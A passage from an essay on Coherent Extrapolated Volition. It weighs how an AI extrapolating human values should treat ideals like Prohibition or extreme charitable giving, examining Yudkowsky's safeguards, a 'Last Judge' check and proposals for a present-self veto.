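A commenter on Armstrong's post agreed that far-mode ideals are a poor guide and suggested that the AI should not rely on them. It should model what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same results from each course of action as the AI does, rather than tell him that God does not exist and record how he shouts at it. The commenter thought this would mostly eliminate far mode, except where it would apply to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". When another reader asked whether this had always been the plan, the commenter said the issue had not been explicit at the time, and the right balance between people's verbal decisions and their urges was still uncertain.

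Under this method, an American voter in 1919 would have had to consider what life would be like under a ban on alcohol, as well as whether the nation should be sober. The AI would have modelled his reaction to a Saturday night in 1928, when he can't buy a beer after work and his cousin is in prison for selling one, and to the neighbour who used to spend his wages on drink and now brings them home. The voter might still have supported a ban, but with a better understanding of what it would do.

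Near mode also has biases. Lincoln's friend Joshua Speed condemned slavery in the abstract while owning slaves. A concrete scenario would have shown Speed what abolition would do to his own household, and he might then have cared less about the people it would free. An AI that removed far mode from his thinking could have removed his objection to slavery. The method works only if the scenarios include the lives of everyone the choice affects, and if the person takes those lives as seriously as his own.

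Another reply is that wiser people would drop an ideal that made everyone miserable. Yudkowsky argues that when someone pictures a horrible result of CEV, the AI would extrapolate the part of him that reacts with "Yuck", not the part that imagined the result. If a world of forced sobriety disgusts people, the AI has to take their disgust into account.

This answers the objection only if the disgust survives the extrapolation. The person I wish I were may be less attached to wine, and a thoroughly ascetic self would feel no disgust at a dry world. It is also easy to assume that wiser people would agree with you. A reader of Armstrong's post parodied this assumption by claiming that his opponents disagree with him only because of deprived childhoods, bad mathematics or neuroses, and that CEV would cure them. A puritan could be equally confident that CEV would lead everyone to give up drinking.

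### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, as when he has only a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when he would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he did not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to him as he is now. He would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, see the point of one at a medium distance after long education and argument, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

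Americans who thought Prohibition had failed but still supported it had a muddled wish, so the AI in Yudkowsky's scheme would give it less weight than the much clearer wish of drinkers who openly opposed the ban. Since the scheme can favour a minority with strong wishes over a confused majority, the drinkers might well have prevailed.

Distance helps less with Armstrong's seventh self, because the first Armstrong fully understands what this self wants and rejects it. Yudkowsky describes wishes that a person would accept at once, would accept eventually or could not understand, but says little about wishes that a person understands and still finds repugnant.

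Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before warning them away from one they would regret. If our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI would have good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but little reason to fill their lives with cheesecake now.

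This protection is weaker against a puritan than it looks, because most of his demands are prohibitions. He can present his ban on drink as a warning from our wiser selves, and the rule favours warnings. The best answer is another part of the same scheme, under which the AI needs less agreement to rule out only a narrow range of possible futures. A ban on drinking rules out every future in which anybody has a glass of wine, which is a very wide range, so it should need much more agreement than a ban on, say, selling gin to children.

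Yudkowsky soon became unsure about building these rules in from the start, because rules requiring compromise would be hard to remove, even if people later found better ones. He demoted them to auxiliary rules, which humanity's extrapolated volition might adopt for itself. He did the same with another protection against puritanism, the rule that the AI should set a few understandable background conditions and not manage the details of individual lives. An AI that started without these rules would protect drinkers only if the extrapolated people wanted it to.

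The remaining safeguards deal well with uncertainty and disagreement. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down. Where people's extrapolated wishes could settle in several different places, Yudkowsky wanted it to keep satisfactory options open without choosing between them. But these measures would not stop an ideal that everyone's extrapolated selves clearly agreed on and that people today would hate.

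Yudkowsky also refused to write a bill of rights for such cases into the initial design, because he expected to get some of the protections wrong and thought that choosing them would amount to taking over the world. He held to this even when he considered the possibility that only a fifth of humanity is kind and that the rest would vote for rules the fifth found horrible. Giving each person a separate extrapolation might confine the puritan's strictness to himself. Yudkowsky thought, however, that a collective system could later choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse.

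### Whether present selves should have a veto

Armstrong wanted his initial values to dominate whenever they conflicted badly with those of his later selves. One reader suggested that an AI could do this by treating any change to a person's values as an action and predicting all the further changes that would follow. It would refuse to make the first change if the person, as he is now, would find the result unpalatable. The AI would still help Ruth give 3 per cent, but it would stop well short of 77 per cent.

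The same reader saw the drawback that the veto would preserve a committed racist's racism, because he would never accept a version of himself who, with more knowledge and fewer biases, had stopped being racist. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposed rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He would have predicted the consequences correctly but been wrong to object to them. Someone else compared people using the veto to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play as adults, and who set out to solve the "problem of growing up".

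The commenters looked for compromises. One was to let a person's values move only two or three steps from where they are now. Ruth would then stop at about 10 per cent, but the limit is arbitrary, and a racist who needed five steps to change his mind would stop too soon. Another was to have each self approve the next, but this would not stop Ruth, because all her selves would approve. A third was to simulate an argument between a person's present and final selves, and accept the change only if the present self was convinced. The AI would then have to distinguish good arguments from hypnosis or manipulation. One commenter suggested restricting the two selves to typed statements of what would probably follow from what, but wondered how many racists would change their minds that way.

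Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and he thought that even abolitionists might have doubted abolition if they had known it would lead to interracial marriage. He was certain that something about any good future would horrify people today. Yet he did not rule out appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome of the AI's plans and could approve or reject them, but not redesign them to suit himself. The value of this check would depend largely on whether the judge could tell a moral advance that shocked him from a mistake.

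The example of 1800 leaves out the nearly 900,000 American slaves who would also have had a veto. They would hardly have rejected abolition because of whom their descendants might marry. A veto keeps things as they are, so it favours whoever is already comfortable. If masters and slaves could each veto changes to slavery, slavery would continue.

A veto is much easier to defend when the ideal concerns a person's own life. If Ruth refuses to become someone who gives away three-quarters of her income, nobody has a special claim on that money, and she can still change her mind later. Kant, who tolerated pretence only until people had firm principles, also expected them to reach those principles through their own practice. Letting Ruth's present self veto the giving leaves her time for that practice.

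Drinking falls between these cases. Many of the women who campaigned for temperance had husbands who drank their wages or beat them, and most had no vote when the movement began. A veto for drinkers alone would have ignored these women. But they needed protection from particular men, which a law dealing with violence and squandered wages could have provided without closing every bar in the country.
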